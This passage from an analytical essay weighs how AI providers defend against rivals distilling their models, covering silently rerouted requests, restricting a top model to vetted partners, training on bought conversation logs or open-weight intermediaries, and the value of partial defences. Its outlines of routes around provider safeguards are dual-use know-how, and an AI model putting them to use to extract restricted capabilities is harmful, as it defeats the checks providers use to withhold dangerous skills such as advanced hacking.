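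Accounts differ on what the hidden safeguard was for. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a critical post written before the change, says Anthropic openly switched suspected distillation requests to Opus from the start. It objects instead that Anthropic silently withheld help with developing frontier language models. This account seems more likely, because Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's documentation on safeguards for frontier model development. The objection to secrecy applies to either purpose.

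Changes too subtle for a customer to notice probably also do little damage to a student, since the OpenThoughts and s1 students learned well from traces that included many wrong answers. Errors designed to mislead a student could do more harm, but the agencies report that the Chinese companies check for such countermeasures.

### Restricting or withholding the best model

A provider can also sell its best model only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale in September 2026 but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic originally restricted Mythos because it feared misuse, but the restriction also keeps the model's outputs from most rivals.

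This restriction mainly protects the skills that Fable's filters hold back, such as advanced hacking. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. A rival could therefore learn much of what Mythos can do by using Fable.

OpenAI warns that a student model trained on many ordinary answers about coding and defensive cybersecurity may learn skills that also apply to attacks. To rule this out, a provider would have to stop helping customers with a lot of normal programming.

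Keeping a model entirely private stops rivals from training directly on its outputs and lengthens their lag by as long as the model is withheld. But the leader loses the sales that help pay for its research. If another company sells a model nearly as good, customers and distillers can use that one instead, so a leader that withdraws alone may lose income without gaining much of a lead.

### Second-hand text and second-hand teachers

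A follower can train on other people's conversations with a leading model, as Vicuna's training on ShareGPT conversations showed. Companies that use a leading model keep records of their conversations with it, and a follower could buy those records. The provider would see only a customer doing ordinary work, and the provider's contract with that customer wouldn't bind the follower.

Encryption keeps the model's reasoning unreadable in a shared or leaked log, but it can't protect the answers, because the customer has to be able to read them. A log of real work may also contain good questions that a rival lacks.

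According to The Tribune, Anthropic reports that some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models went to Claude instead. One, linked to China's army, was a request to analyze surveillance camera footage. The article does not mention whether Moonshot kept the answers, but if it did, it has real users' questions paired with Claude's replies.

Open-weight models give rivals another indirect route to a leading model's skills. Anthropic accuses Zhipu AI of extracting cyber skills from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3, which a US government centre has called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can train another model on its outputs, and Anthropic cannot see or block those requests.

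Second-hand copying adds delay and loses some capability. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leaders in cyber skills. A developer that took another six weeks to collect GLM-5.3's text and fine-tune a student on it would be about eight months behind, or more if the student fell short of GLM-5.3. But to close this route, a provider would have to stop every capable follower that publishes its weights, since one successful copy can serve all the others. The provider also can't recall weights or text already in circulation.

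### The case for a partial defence

These routes make it practically impossible for a provider to prevent distillation completely while selling access to a model. The provider would have to distinguish a few thousand training requests from a few thousand ordinary ones, and also control what every honest customer does with the answers.

A partial defence can still slow followers down. In the earlier lag model, a follower took half a month to collect its text. If it still collected the same amount but at a tenth of the speed, it would need five months, adding four and a half months to its lag. That is close to the most such a defence could achieve, because a real follower would make do with less text, switch to another provider or use an open-weight teacher. Anthropic therefore argues that other model developers and cloud platforms need to take part.

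The value of the defence is also limited by how much the text it protects helps rivals. Even a perfect block might lengthen the American lead by only a few weeks if Lambert is right that most of a Chinese model's ability comes from its developer's own RL. But if the NSA, CISA and FBI are right that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, turning away a few trillion tokens is a small sacrifice for months of extra lead.

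Anthropic and OpenAI worry about student models that lack their teachers' safeguards, and this concern doesn't depend on how far ahead the leading model is overall. Delaying the transfer of one dangerous skill by a few months could be worthwhile even if the follower's model were just as good at everything else.
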